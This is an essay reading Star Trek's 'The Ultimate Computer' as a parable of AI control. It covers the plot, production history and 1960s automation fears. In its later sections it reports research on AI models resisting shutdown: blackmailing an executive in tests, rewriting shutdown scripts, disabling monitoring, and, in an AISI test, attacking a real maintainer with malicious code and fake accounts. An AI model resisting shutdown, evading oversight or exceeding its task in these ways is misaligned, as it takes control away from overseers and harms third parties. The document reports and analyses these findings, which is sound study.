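# Star Trek's "The Ultimate Computer": the M-5 as an early parable of AI control

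## What happens in "The Ultimate Computer", and how was it written?

"The Ultimate Computer" is an episode of the American television series *Star Trek* in which an experimental computer, the M-5, takes command of a starship, kills hundreds of people during a training exercise and resists attempts to switch it off. NBC first broadcast it on 8 March 1968, towards the end of the show's second season. Gene Roddenberry created the series, which ran from September 1966 to June 1969 and follows the starship Enterprise, a heavily armed exploration ship. The episode predates the research field of AI alignment by decades, but its plot is about the problem that field studies, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. In the M-5's case, its maker intends it to save lives.

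James T. Kirk (William Shatner) captains the Enterprise. Spock (Leonard Nimoy), his science officer, comes from the planet Vulcan, prizes logic and holds an expert's rating in computers. Leonard McCoy (DeForest Kelley) is the ship's doctor and distrusts the M-5 from the start. Dr. Richard Daystrom (William Marshall) invented the computers that starships already use and has now built the M-5 to run a ship almost alone. Commodore Robert Wesley (Barry Russo), who outranks Kirk, commands the starship Lexington and leads the ships that will test the M-5.

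### The plot

Starfleet, the service these ships belong to, summons the Enterprise to a space station without saying why and moves most of the crew to a holding area. A starship normally carries 430 people (Great Books Guy, 2022), but twenty, including Daystrom, stay aboard.

Wesley comes aboard to explain. The M-5 is the fifth of Daystrom's "multitronic" units, which use a technology invented for the episode as the successor to the "duotronic" computers already on starships. Daystrom says the first four units were not entirely successful. The fifth has done well in simulations, and Starfleet now wants to test it under real conditions. According to the fan-written page *M-5 drill*, the programme consists of routine research problems, some navigation and finally war games, in which other starships stage mock attacks on the Enterprise with their weapons at harmless power. Starfleet hopes for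 an advance as great as warp drive, the engine that lets its ships travel faster than light.

The first tasks go well. The M-5 brings the ship into orbit around the planet Alpha Carinae II and recommends a landing party. *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010), an episode guide on the publisher's site Tor.com, points out that the computer's scan of the planet matches Spock's. The M-5 picks the same astrobiologist as Kirk but a different geologist, and it leaves out Kirk and McCoy as "non-essential personnel".

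Kirk's chief engineer, Montgomery Scott, then finds that the power and environmental controls have gone off on decks 4 and 5, and he traces the cause to the M-5. Daystrom explains that the crew quarters on those decks are empty and don't need power. Spock observes that the M-5 is drawing more power than before, and Daystrom replies that it needs more. Soon the sickbay goes dark too, and McCoy comes to the bridge.

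Two ships, the Lexington and the Excalibur, now approach without warning and begin an unscheduled drill. DITL's *The M-5 Debacle*, a fan reconstruction of the fighting, puts the phasers, the ships' beam weapons, at one per cent of full power. The M-5 manoeuvres and returns fire faster than a human crew could, and Wesley awards it the win, with a joke at Kirk's expense. So far, the machine's behaviour can reasonably be defended. Switching off the lights in empty rooms is sensible, and a computer with more to do may well need more electricity. But these explanations all come from Daystrom, the M-5's designer, whose career depends on the test.

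The sensors next detect a ship that is not part of the drill, the Woden, an old ore freighter converted to run without a crew. Although the freighter poses no threat, the M-5 changes course to intercept it, speeds up, destroys it with photon torpedoes and returns to its earlier course. Nobody dies, but Kirk orders the test to stop. He, Scott and the helmsman, Sulu, all fail to regain manual control. When Kirk walks up to the M-5 to turn it off, a force field throws him back.

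Scott then sends an engineer, Ensign Harper, to cut the machine's power supply. As Harper moves in, the M-5 connects itself to the warp engines with a beam of energy that vaporises him, the first death of the episode. Daystrom says that the M-5 needed a new power source and "the crewman merely got in the way", as quoted in TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*. Kirk asks how long it will be before everyone else gets in the way. Spock and Scott try to bypass the computer further down the line but fail, because it has already moved its controls elsewhere.

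Daystrom only now explains how he built the M-5. He first tells Kirk that he has impressed human engrams on its circuits. In the episode, engrams are the patterns of a person's mind, and copying them is supposed to let the computer think as a person does. Later, with people dying, he admits that the engrams are his own. Starfleet had therefore put a copy of one man's mind in charge of a starship without the captain or the ship's computer expert knowing.

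By then the war games proper have begun. The Lexington, the Excalibur, the Hood and the Potemkin close in, and their commanders expect phasers at minimum power. The M-5 fires at full power and blocks all communications, so Kirk can't warn anyone. From the bridge of the Lexington, it looks as if Kirk has gone mad. *Episode Review of Star Trek*, on a University of Maryland web server, reasonably finds it odd that Wesley never seems to suspect the computer, though he knows it is running the ship. Wesley keeps pleading with Kirk to stop, then asks Starfleet Command for permission to destroy the Enterprise.

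Accounts of the episode differ on how many people die, mainly because the dialogue gives the losses in stages. Great Books Guy counts 53 dead on the Lexington and 12 on the Excalibur, with 1,600 people still in danger. The Lexington figure stays the same for the rest of the episode, and StarTrek.com, the franchise's official site, repeats it in *Celebrating the Ships of the Line* (2014). But the 12 deaths on the Excalibur are only those from the first attack. The M-5 strikes the ship again and kills everyone left aboard, according to the entry on the Excalibur's crew in the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha. The closing scenes support this, since there are no life readings on the Excalibur when Kirk confronts the computer.

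The episode never gives the size of that crew. Kirk speaks of 1,600 people on the four attacking ships, from which Memory Alpha infers about 400 on each, assuming equal crews. A normal starship has 430. Adding the Lexington's dead and Harper brings the number of people killed by the M-5 to roughly 450. This total is an estimate, but it is safe to say that hundreds died, and a figure of 65 for the two ships is too low.

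Kirk demands that Daystrom reason with the M-5. Daystrom tries, and he has some reason to think it will respond to him, since it is modeled on his own mind. But he soon starts talking about himself. He describes spending twenty years trying to prove that his early successes were no accident, while colleagues laughed at the "boy wonder" and grew famous on his work. McCoy sees a breakdown coming. Daystrom ends by shouting that he and the M-5 are invincible, and Spock knocks him out with a Vulcan neck pinch.

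Wesley now has permission to fire. Kirk speaks to the M-5 himself and gets it to acknowledge that it has committed murder and that the penalty is death. It shuts itself down and drops the ship's shields, and Spock and Scott hurry to disconnect it before it can recover.

That leaves the Enterprise helpless in front of three armed ships whose commanders think Kirk has been killing their colleagues. Scott can't restore communications in time, so Kirk orders the shields to stay down and gambles that Wesley will not fire on a ship that does not defend itself. Wesley calls off the attack at the last moment. McCoy credits compassion, "the one thing no machine ever had". Daystrom, sedated and restrained, awaits transfer to a rehabilitation centre, and the Enterprise sets course back to the starbase. The crew never overpowers the M-5, and even after it stops, their survival depends on the judgement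 of Wesley, who does not know what has happened on board.

### The script, the casting and the broadcast

Laurence N. Wolfe, a mathematician fascinated by computers, wrote the original story. He submitted it without a commission, and *Star Trek* did not usually take scripts that way. Accounts usually credit the novelist Ray Bradbury with getting it accepted. According to *Final Frontier Friday*, a column on ScienceFiction.com, Wolfe knew Bradbury, Bradbury knew Roddenberry, and Bradbury passed the script along as a favour. Great Books Guy tells the same story and adds that Roddenberry had always wanted a script by Bradbury, which would have made him more willing to listen.

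Both of these are retellings from decades after the event. Roddenberry's papers, at the University of California, Los Angeles, would be better evidence. The Online Archive of California's *Finding aid for the Gene Roddenberry Star Trek Television Series Collection* lists eighteen memos and letters about the episode, dated from 13 October to 13 December 1967. The correspondents and subjects it names are Roddenberry, Robert Justman, D. C. Fontana, Stanley Robertson and Wolfe. Bradbury's absence is only weak evidence against the Bradbury story, which is plausible but still hearsay. A favour between friends could easily have left no memo, and a catalogue entry need not mention every name in a folder.

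The episode went from first teleplay to the end of filming in about two months. The fan-written page *The Ultimate Computer (episode)* dates Wolfe's first teleplay to 13 October 1967, the same day as the earliest memo in the archive. Roddenberry's papers also hold an annotated 68-page teleplay under Wolfe's name from 9 November. Fontana, a writer on the show's staff, then took over. Her drafts run from 1 to 6 December, and filming began on the 7th. The producer, John Meredyth Lucas, was still changing pages on the 11th and 13th, and filming ended on the 14th. Cal State Fullerton's catalogue record *Wolfe, Laurence N* lists another copy of the script, dated 5 to 11 December, which fits this sequence.

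Lucas bought the story partly because everything could happen aboard the Enterprise, so it needed no new sets and would be quick and cheap to make. Television people call this kind of episode a bottle show. The small cast and the dark, empty ship suit a plot about a crew that nobody needs. Lucas decided to direct the episode himself.

Fontana's rewrite shifted the episode's focus to Kirk and his fear that a machine will replace him. In a video for the home release of the series, James Doohan, who plays Scott and voices the M-5, recalled that Wolfe had become so absorbed in the computer and its creator that the regular characters dropped out of the original script. "Even Captain Kirk was hardly in the show," he said, according to the entertainment site Heavy.

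Traces of both versions may survive on screen. The m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2015) attributes the first half, where Kirk wonders what he would be without a ship, to Fontana, and the second, where an inventor and his computer break down together, to Wolfe. This judgement is based on style and should be treated cautiously without a comparison of the drafts. But it agrees with Doohan's recollection and would explain why the episode seems to change subject halfway through. Once the Woden blows up, Kirk's worry about his job almost disappears and the story is largely about Daystrom and the M-5, as Wolfe's script reportedly was from the beginning.

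William Marshall, an African American actor with a deep baritone voice who had often played Othello on stage, played the inventor, whom an early draft called John Daystrom. In an interview with the *Star Trek* fan club's magazine, quoted by the m0vie blog, Marshall said the part "had been written originally for a white actor". His agent suggested him to Roddenberry, who had not thought of him and was delighted. The script never mentions Daystrom's race, but the casting still mattered to viewers when the episode aired in 1968, four weeks before the assassination of Martin Luther King. The science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer, cited in the same review, singles out the moments when the white captain calls the black scientist "sir".

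Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* reached cinemas less than a month after the episode was broadcast. It too has a computer, HAL 9000, that runs a spaceship and kills members of the crew, and critics have paired the two ever since. *Star Trek (1966-69)*, part of a media-history project at the University of Southern California, compares them and calls the episode "a deliberate and insistent, humanist critique of computing". It also notes that HAL is a character with a name, whereas the M-5 has only a model number and a personality that turns out to belong to the man who built it. The episode can't have imitated the finished film, because Lucas had completed shooting in mid-December 1967, more than three months before the film's release.

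## Is it a story about losing one's job to a machine?

In the half of the episode that Fontana's rewrite brought forward, Kirk isn't sure he has any right to object to the M-5, because it does his work well.

### "Captain Dunsel"

Kirk first compares badly with the M-5 when they each choose a landing party for Alpha Carinae II. According to Reactor's *The Ultimate Computer*, the M-5 passes over his geologist for a lower-ranking one who once served on a merchant ship in the sector. Michelle Erica Green (2006), in *The Ultimate Computer*, a review for the fan site TrekToday, remarks that the computer knows Kirk's crew better than he does. Even its decision to leave the captain behind looks sensible, since, as Green points out, first officers in the later *Star Trek* series keep telling their captains not to join dangerous landing parties. In Kirk's defence, *Episode Review of Star Trek* suggests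 that he and McCoy have enough general experience to notice things that a specialist would miss. That may well be true, but most people would say the same if a computer considered them non-essential.

After the first mock battle, Wesley insults Kirk by sending his compliments to the M-5 and his regards to "Captain Dunsel". Kirk leaves the bridge. McCoy doesn't know the word, and Spock tells him, in dialogue quoted by TrekCore, that midshipmen at Starfleet Academy use it for a part that serves no useful purpose.

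Kirk has doubted his own motives since the machine came aboard. *Star Trek Computing* (2015), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, quotes his conversation with McCoy at length. Kirk says he feels a "Red Alert" at the back of his head and thinks the M-5 is dangerous, but can't say why. He then wonders whether he is only afraid of losing his job, or the prestige and power that go with it. "Am I that petty?" he asks. McCoy replies that everyone is sorry for "the other guy" who loses his job to a machine, but that it is different when the job is your own, and always will be.

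The plot supports McCoy's point, perhaps unintentionally. Nobody on the Enterprise mentions the people who worked on the freighter Woden before its conversion. The episode also never returns to the roughly four hundred members of Kirk's crew who left at the space station and would all lose their posts if the test succeeded.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

American viewers had been hearing for most of the decade that machines might take people's jobs. In 1962, President Kennedy told a press conference that keeping full employment while automation replaced men was "the major domestic challenge", as quoted by ITIF (2018), a technology think tank. Unemployment had risen from 5.0 per cent in June 1959 to 7.1 per cent in May 1961, and, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014), many people blamed machines.

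The best-known warning came from the social scientist Donald Michael. In his pamphlet *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, Michael (1962) used his new word, "cybernation", to cover both automatic machinery and computers. He predicted that within twenty years they would take over most of the routine factory and office tasks that machines could do. A later summary by Gregory Woirol, quoted by the m0vie blog, overstates this by having Michael predict that computers would do "all the work". Michael expected some people to remain in jobs that needed judgement and a high level of training. Still, Dissent's reviewer, in a piece also titled *Cybernation*, found it hard to imagine a recent work that cast a harsher light on the future of society.

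Michael's chapter on middle managers comes closest to Kirk's situation. He thought they had more of their lives invested in success and status than any other group, and he could not see where they would go if computers replaced them, because other firms would have to computerise too to compete, government was already doing so, and there was room for only a few at the top. He also quoted a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* forecast that computers would take planning away from middle managers while top managers kept more of the creative work.

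In the test, Starfleet treats Kirk as a middle manager. It decides to automate his ship without asking him, and Wesley, his superior, jokingly calls him a Dunsel. One reader of the m0vie blog asks why Wesley is so cheerful, since the M-5 would presumably make a Dunsel of him too. The blogger guesses that Wesley sees himself as management and expects to direct the automated ships from above. This is speculation, but it closely matches the 1958 forecast.

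McCoy's job is at risk too. Michael expected computers to take over much of doctors' routine work, including some diagnosis. Spock teases McCoy that no program is available to replace a ship's surgeon "immediately", which implies that one might be later.

By the time the episode was broadcast, however, the scare had lost much of its force. Unemployment was down to 3.8 per cent in February 1966, when the federal National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress reported on the subject in *Technology and the American Economy*. The chairman's introduction acknowledges the fear that machines would eventually eliminate "all but a few jobs", but the commission blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak demand. It concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", in a passage that Conversable Economist quotes.

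The commission was right about the economy of the 1960s. But its answer doesn't help Kirk, who wants this job and isn't worried about being out of work. Daystrom has already told him there are other things he could do, and Kirk agrees.

### What would Kirk lose?

Kirk never mentions his pay. He recites a line from John Masefield's poem "Sea-Fever" about a tall ship and a star to steer her by, and tells McCoy that a captain can still feel the ship is his, even without wind and water. He tells Daystrom there are "certain things men must do to remain men".

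*Chaos and Control*, the University of Southern California project that calls the episode a humanist critique, traces how American film and television criticised computers between 1950 and 1980. In it, the media scholar Steve Anderson finds the same fears about work in Kirk's worry as in *Desk Set*, a 1957 comedy about a research department that expects a computer to replace it. But he argues that Kirk is not against technology, since Kirk is happy to use it for his own purposes and objects only when human priorities have to give way to those of machines.

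Anderson makes that point about Kirk in general, while discussing an earlier episode, "A Taste of Armageddon", in which two planets fight a war by computer simulation and the people counted as casualties report to be killed. The point also fits the M-5 well. Kirk doesn't object to the computers that already run the Enterprise. When McCoy reminds him that Daystrom designed those too, Kirk answers, "Under human control."

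So Anderson's reading is compatible with the one about jobs, and in Kirk's case the two are hard to separate. A bank could replace a clerk with a computer and leave its managers fully in charge. But Kirk's job is to command the ship, so if the M-5 takes it, humans lose control of the ship too. Kirk therefore can't settle whether he is being petty, because his selfish reason for opposing the machine and his good reason would lead him to say the same things.

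### Daystrom's case for the M-5

Daystrom thinks Kirk's objection is selfish. He suggests that Kirk doesn't want to lose the "prestige and ceremony" of a captain, and adds that a computer can do the job without them. He argues that the machine would save lives. "Men no longer need die in space or on some alien world," he says, in a speech that the m0vie blog quotes. In his view, they could go on to greater things than gathering facts and dying for territory that isn't theirs to give or take.

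This argument is stronger than the episode makes it seem. The m0vie blog calls it a charge that *Star Trek* cannot answer, since the second season had been killing off minor crew members to keep up the tension. If a machine could survey a dangerous planet as well as a landing party, Starfleet would need a much better reason to send people than a captain's love of tall ships.

The first of two serious replies is that the crew may not want Daystrom's protection. In her review of the episode, the television critic Billie Doux doubts that people who serve on starships would want to avoid the danger, and jokes that science-fiction fans would have killed for the chance. She has a point about volunteers, but they can accept a risk and still be better off without it.

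The other reply concerns the "greater things", which Daystrom never specifies. Michael had already asked what people would do with themselves "day after day", throughout their long lives, once machines had taken over the routine work. Nobody, he wrote, had seriously worked out what activities could absorb most men and women for most of their adult years. Kirk illustrates the problem, because command absorbs him and Daystrom proposes to relieve him of it.

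It is harder to say whether Daystrom believes his own argument. *Episode Review of Star Trek* raises the possibility that he developed his generous aims later, to justify his obsession with the M-5. His motives affect how an audience hears him, though they don't settle whether he is right. He also makes the speech after the M-5 has killed Harper, when he is starting to break down, so the strongest case for automation comes from the character viewers are by then least inclined to trust.

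### What if the M-5 had worked?

Green thinks this is an evasion. She argues that Daystrom and his computer both had to be mad so that the story could avoid the question of what would have happened if someone had built a machine that could do everything the M-5 at first seemed able to do. Computational Complexity raises the same question: "But what if the computer just did its job?"

Much of the plot supports her. Kirk's question about whether he is petty never gets an answer, because the M-5 starts killing people and his bad feeling about it turns out to be correct. Green even detects a little pleasure in Kirk at being proved right. Daystrom talks about saving lives, but the M-5 doesn't save one on screen, so the audience can side with Kirk without giving up anything it might want. And since the script puts the failure down to Daystrom's unstable mind, a machine modelled on a steadier person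 might have behaved better. Green wonders how an M-5 with Kirk's engrams would have turned out and thinks it would have made quite an episode.

Still, she goes a little too far. The characters do discuss a working M-5, because until the Woden appears they believe they have one. Just after the computer wins its first mock battle, Spock tells Kirk that computers make "excellent and efficient servants", but that he has no wish to serve under them, because a starship also runs on loyalty to one man. He would refuse to serve under the M-5 even if it kept winning.

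This argument is weak because it assumes a crew. Loyalty to a captain may well make four hundred people work better together, but Daystrom wants a ship with almost nobody aboard, where that loyalty would serve no purpose. Spock explains why he would not want to serve under a computer, but not why anyone should have to serve on a starship once a computer can do the work.

Spock returns to the subject in the closing scene. "I simply maintain that computers are more efficient than human beings, not better," he tells McCoy. McCoy asks which he would rather have around, and Spock says that he has already answered. Here the logical character takes the human side while still holding that computers are more efficient, which counts against Anderson's complaint that the endless sparring between the two men reduces the subject to human feeling against machine logic.

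The line partly answers Green. By its reasoning, a machine might do a job better than a person, but that would not make the machine worth more. Someone in Kirk's position could take some comfort in that. But the line leaves open who should command the ship. Daystrom could fully agree with it, since he never claims that computers are better than people. He wants to send machines into danger because he thinks people matter more.

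In November 2026, panellists at a Philadelphia convention for *Star Trek*'s sixtieth anniversary each had to name the episode that best exemplifies AI. Mark Riedl, who directs the Machine Learning Center at Georgia Tech, chose "The Ultimate Computer". He says in the university's *Fascinating* (2026) that the episode's talk of obsolescence foreshadows the position of software engineers and mathematicians, who now face the prospect of a much smaller job market. He finds it very interesting that people considered this possibility in the 1960s. This is less surprising given that Michael's pamphlet had already counted much of the work of scientists and engineers as routine. Riedl finds a fuller answer in a later series.

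Riedl contrasts the episode with *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987. The computers in that series are powerful enough to do most of the crew's jobs, and in some episodes they carry on when the crew is incapacitated. Yet the people in the series have chosen to rely on human expertise and decisions. Riedl takes this to mean that a society can build machines capable of replacing everyone and still decide not to use them that way.

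Green wanted the script to address this situation, and Riedl is right that it leaves room for a choice. The later series is less clear about the reason for that choice. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity recalls a scene in which the first officer, William Riker, hesitates to let the computer fly the ship through a dangerous stretch of space. Riker says that computers have always impressed him with their ability to take orders, but he is much less convinced that they can give them creatively. He doubts that the computer is good enough, and a better computer would remove that doubt. Riedl's choice becomes difficult only when the crew knows that the machine would command the ship at least as well as they do and has to decide whether to keep a human captain anyway.

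## Why does the M-5 fight to survive?

By the time the crew of the Enterprise wants to turn the M-5 off, it won't let anyone near it. Daystrom wanted to build a machine that would save lives, but it kills people to stay switched on. The dialogue suggests three reasons, and the writers never chose between them. The M-5 tells Kirk that it must survive in order to protect people. It tells Daystrom that its programming includes protection against attack, so he may have built the resistance in. And since it runs on a copy of Daystrom's mind, it may have inherited his fear of becoming irrelevant.

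### Survival as a means to an end

Memory Alpha opens its entry on the M-5 with the line "This unit must survive." When Kirk argues with the computer, it says that its survival protects humanity. Reactor's recap points out that this is basically Daystrom's earlier speech about saving lives.

AI researchers call this instrumental self-preservation. A system tries to keep running because it can't reach its goal otherwise, whether or not it values survival for its own sake. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, which argued from economics that almost any efficient goal-seeking system would tend to avoid shutdown, guard its goal against changes and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated this as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals lead to the same few intermediate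 ones. Even a computer built only to win at chess has a reason to avoid being switched off mid-game.

Some invented numbers show how this would work for the M-5. Suppose it expects to save 1,000 lives if it keeps running. Resisting shutdown will kill 430 people, and shutting down will save nobody. Resistance then comes out 570 lives ahead, so a machine that counts only lives should resist. Now suppose Starfleet has a replacement ready that would save 900. Shutting down is now worth 900 lives and resisting is still worth 570, so the same machine should accept shutdown. In general, it should resist only if

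lives saved by running − lives lost by resisting > lives saved after shutdown.

If a machine also valued its own survival as much as 400 lives, it would score resistance at 970 and the replacement at 900, so it would fight. Offering it a good replacement can therefore help distinguish the two motives.

Nobody makes the M-5 such an offer, but one isn't hard to imagine. Daystrom has built five of these units and could presumably build a sixth. By killing hundreds of people during a test, the M-5 makes Starfleet much less likely to let him. A machine that cared only about sparing crews the dangers of space would have had good reason to shut down without resisting and let its successor do the work.

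The M-5 says at the end that it must survive to protect people, but that reason explains very little of what it did before. It takes no account of Harper, the dead on the Lexington or the crew of the Excalibur until Kirk makes it look at what it has done. It also ignores less harmful ways to stay in operation, although it has already won one mock battle without hurting anybody.

### Self-defence and Daystrom's fear

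When Daystrom tells the M-5 to break off its attack, it replies that its programming includes protection against attack and that it must neutralise enemy vessels. This is reasonable programming for a warship's computer. Earlier, when Kirk says that the machine is learning to kill, Daystrom answers that it is learning to defend itself, which he considers quite different.

A built-in rule of this kind explains fairly well the force field and the attack on four ships that are firing at the Enterprise. It could also explain why the M-5 keeps sending false signals through its old control lines after moving its commands elsewhere, as Memory Alpha describes. But the rule would have to treat the crew as attackers too, and it can't explain the attack on the harmless Woden.

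Daystrom's own fears make more sense of the attack on the ore freighter than the other two reasons do. *The Ultimate Computer (episode)* calls him obsessed with proving himself, and a man like that might want to show everyone what he can do as well as defend himself. An ore freighter would make a convenient target. Nobody in the episode draws this connection, so it is only a guess.

The University of Southern California's *Star Trek (1966-69)* also traces the problem to the inventor, arguing that when a computer in the series behaves antisocially, this is "the fault of the humans who created it". But Daystrom's mind can explain almost anything the M-5 does. In TrekCore's synopsis, the computer repents because Daystrom would abhor the killing. The same engrams account for both the crime and the remorse, and don't let us predict which would come first.

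The three reasons best explain the M-5's behavior when taken together. Daystrom gave the M-5 a rule about defending itself, his frightened mind decides what counts as an attack, and his speech about saving lives supplies a justification afterwards.

### Does the M-5 think the attack is real?

The M-5 answers a mock attack by four starships with full weapons. The obvious explanation is that it mistakes the exercise for a real attack, though it didn't make that mistake in an earlier unscheduled drill against two of the same ships. Since then, the crew had tried to switch it off, which gave it some reason to expect hostility, and it might have seen the approaching ships as a further threat.

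If this was an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Daystrom tells the M-5 that these are Federation starships and that it is killing human beings. It replies that it must survive. Either it doesn't believe the man who built it, or it doesn't think what he says matters.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, faced a similar puzzle in reverse when a model treated real people as part of an exercise. AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

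In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the test. In August AISI could not yet say how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

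The institute's researchers then tried correcting the mistake (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They replayed the moment before the attack with a simulated internet, and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary of earlier progress that the model was working from. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

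Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when asked separately, it needed only about four to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding an explicit section telling it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 trials.

Ignorance can't explain this result, which Järviniemi and colleagues think came from "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They call their evidence for this indirect because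 they lacked details of the training and relied heavily on the model's own written reasoning.

The M-5 might be doing something similar. Calling the starships enemies lets it continue what it is already doing. With hundreds of people dead, it tells Kirk that it cannot murder, because murder is contrary to the laws of man and God. Like Mythos 5, it can state the right principle without applying it to its own conduct. But nobody was trying to switch Mythos 5 off, so the incident is evidence about how a model pursues a task, not about whether it tries to survive.

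### The shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025

A year earlier, in June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested how 16 models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, reacted to being shut down or replaced. According to Chin, each model managed email at a fictional firm and had an ordinary business task. In one scenario, the model learned from the company's messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. The researchers had deliberately removed the less harmful ways for it to achieve its goal. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Anthropic stressed that the situation was artificial and that it had not seen such conduct in real use.

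Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, ran a more mechanical test in May 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. (Later in his article, Chin says they complied least, which contradicts his own account of the results.) In October, Palisade made it clearer in the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else they contained. Most models then resisted less, but Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time.

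These models are now old. Chin reports that recent Claude models never or almost never resort to blackmail in Anthropic's original test. The AISI findings are less reassuring because they concern newer models that broke limits to complete a task, with no threat of shutdown. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Astra usually wrote that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its figure harder to interpret.

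Later Anthropic models did much better, with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had become better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

### Pursuing a goal or copying a story?

Researchers disagree about why a model would resist being switched off. Chin defends the instrumental explanation, that a capable system with a goal, the right tools and some awareness of its situation will sometimes find it useful to stay on. He rejects any idea of a survival instinct. He can cite tests that Apollo Research, another evaluator, ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When strongly instructed to pursue its goal, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent of tests. Without those instructions, the rate was below 1 per cent. Palisade suggested that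 training may be a cause, because a model rewarded for correct answers in maths and coding may also learn to work around obstacles.

One of Palisade's results fits this explanation less well. Models resisted shutdown more when they were told they would never run again. That warning should make little difference to a system whose only goal is to finish its current maths problems. The result makes more sense if the model has learned from human writing that a permanent end is worse than a temporary one, though Palisade's test wasn't designed to show this.

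The other explanation is imitation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including many stories in which computers turn on people, and they may imitate the AIs they read about. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch and changing only what they read about AI. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The filter would probably have removed a summary of "The Ultimate Computer" too. Two more models read the ordinary text plus about one per cent of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

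The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The bad action usually offered an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Some scenarios resembled those in the synthetic documents, and others did not.

| What the model read | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
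| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones, and the added bad examples made no difference outside the scenarios they covered. The benefit of the good examples also lasted through further training as an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. More surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to such stories may make bad behaviour easier to train away later.

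This is good evidence that text about AI can shape a model's answers, but it doesn't show that imitation caused the resistance in Palisade's tests. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, so the answers tend to reflect what its training text says about AI assistants. The models were also too small to carry out long tasks with tools.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic found a similar effect in larger models. According to Chin, training on examples of AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in Anthropic's test from 65 to 19 per cent. Because the training combined the two, we can't tell from that figure how much the stories contributed.

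The two explanations can both be true. A model might learn from stories that an AI resists shutdown, and then learn from its rewards to get past obstacles.

### Engrams and training data

Daystrom's method has something in common with training a language model. He copied a person instead of writing out rules for thought, and developers train models on human writing because nobody knows how to express everything it contains as rules. In both cases, the machine picks up more than its builder intended. Daystrom wanted to give the M-5 his powers of reasoning, but he also gave it his conscience and resentment.

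But the M-5 has one man's mind, while a language model learns from the writing of many people, who disagree with one another and often write about characters unlike themselves. No single author's breakdown could plausibly explain the model's behavior. Starfleet could have learned much about the M-5 by examining Daystrom, if it had known whose engrams were inside. A language model has no such person to examine, so researchers have to test the model itself.

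Developers can also change the mix of training data. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of good examples by adding them only in the last tenth of the initial training. At least as the episode presents his method, Daystrom had nothing comparable to add, because everything the M-5 knew about being a person came from him.

The text a language model learns from also includes decades of stories about AIs. The model learns to play the part of an AI assistant from that text, so a story about a computer that refuses to be switched off can be directly relevant to that role. The M-5's engrams, by contrast, came from a human, Daystrom, and the fear they seem to have carried into the machine was his fear that younger colleagues had overtaken him.

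## Why can the crew not switch the M-5 off, and why does Kirk's argument work?

Whatever makes the M-5 resist being switched off, it succeeds because Starfleet has given it the means. By the time anyone wants to stop it, it runs the engines, weapons, helm and radio, so the crew has very little left to use against it.

### How the crew loses control

The M-5 has an off switch, although McCoy complains that it doesn't. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Daystrom fits Kirk's command chair with a cut-off switch before the test, which should return the ship to manual control. Kirk tries it when the M-5 goes after the Woden, and nothing happens. The episode doesn't explain why. Most likely the switch only signals the M-5 to release control, and the M-5 can ignore the signal. Sulu's controls at the helm and Scott's in engineering don't work either.

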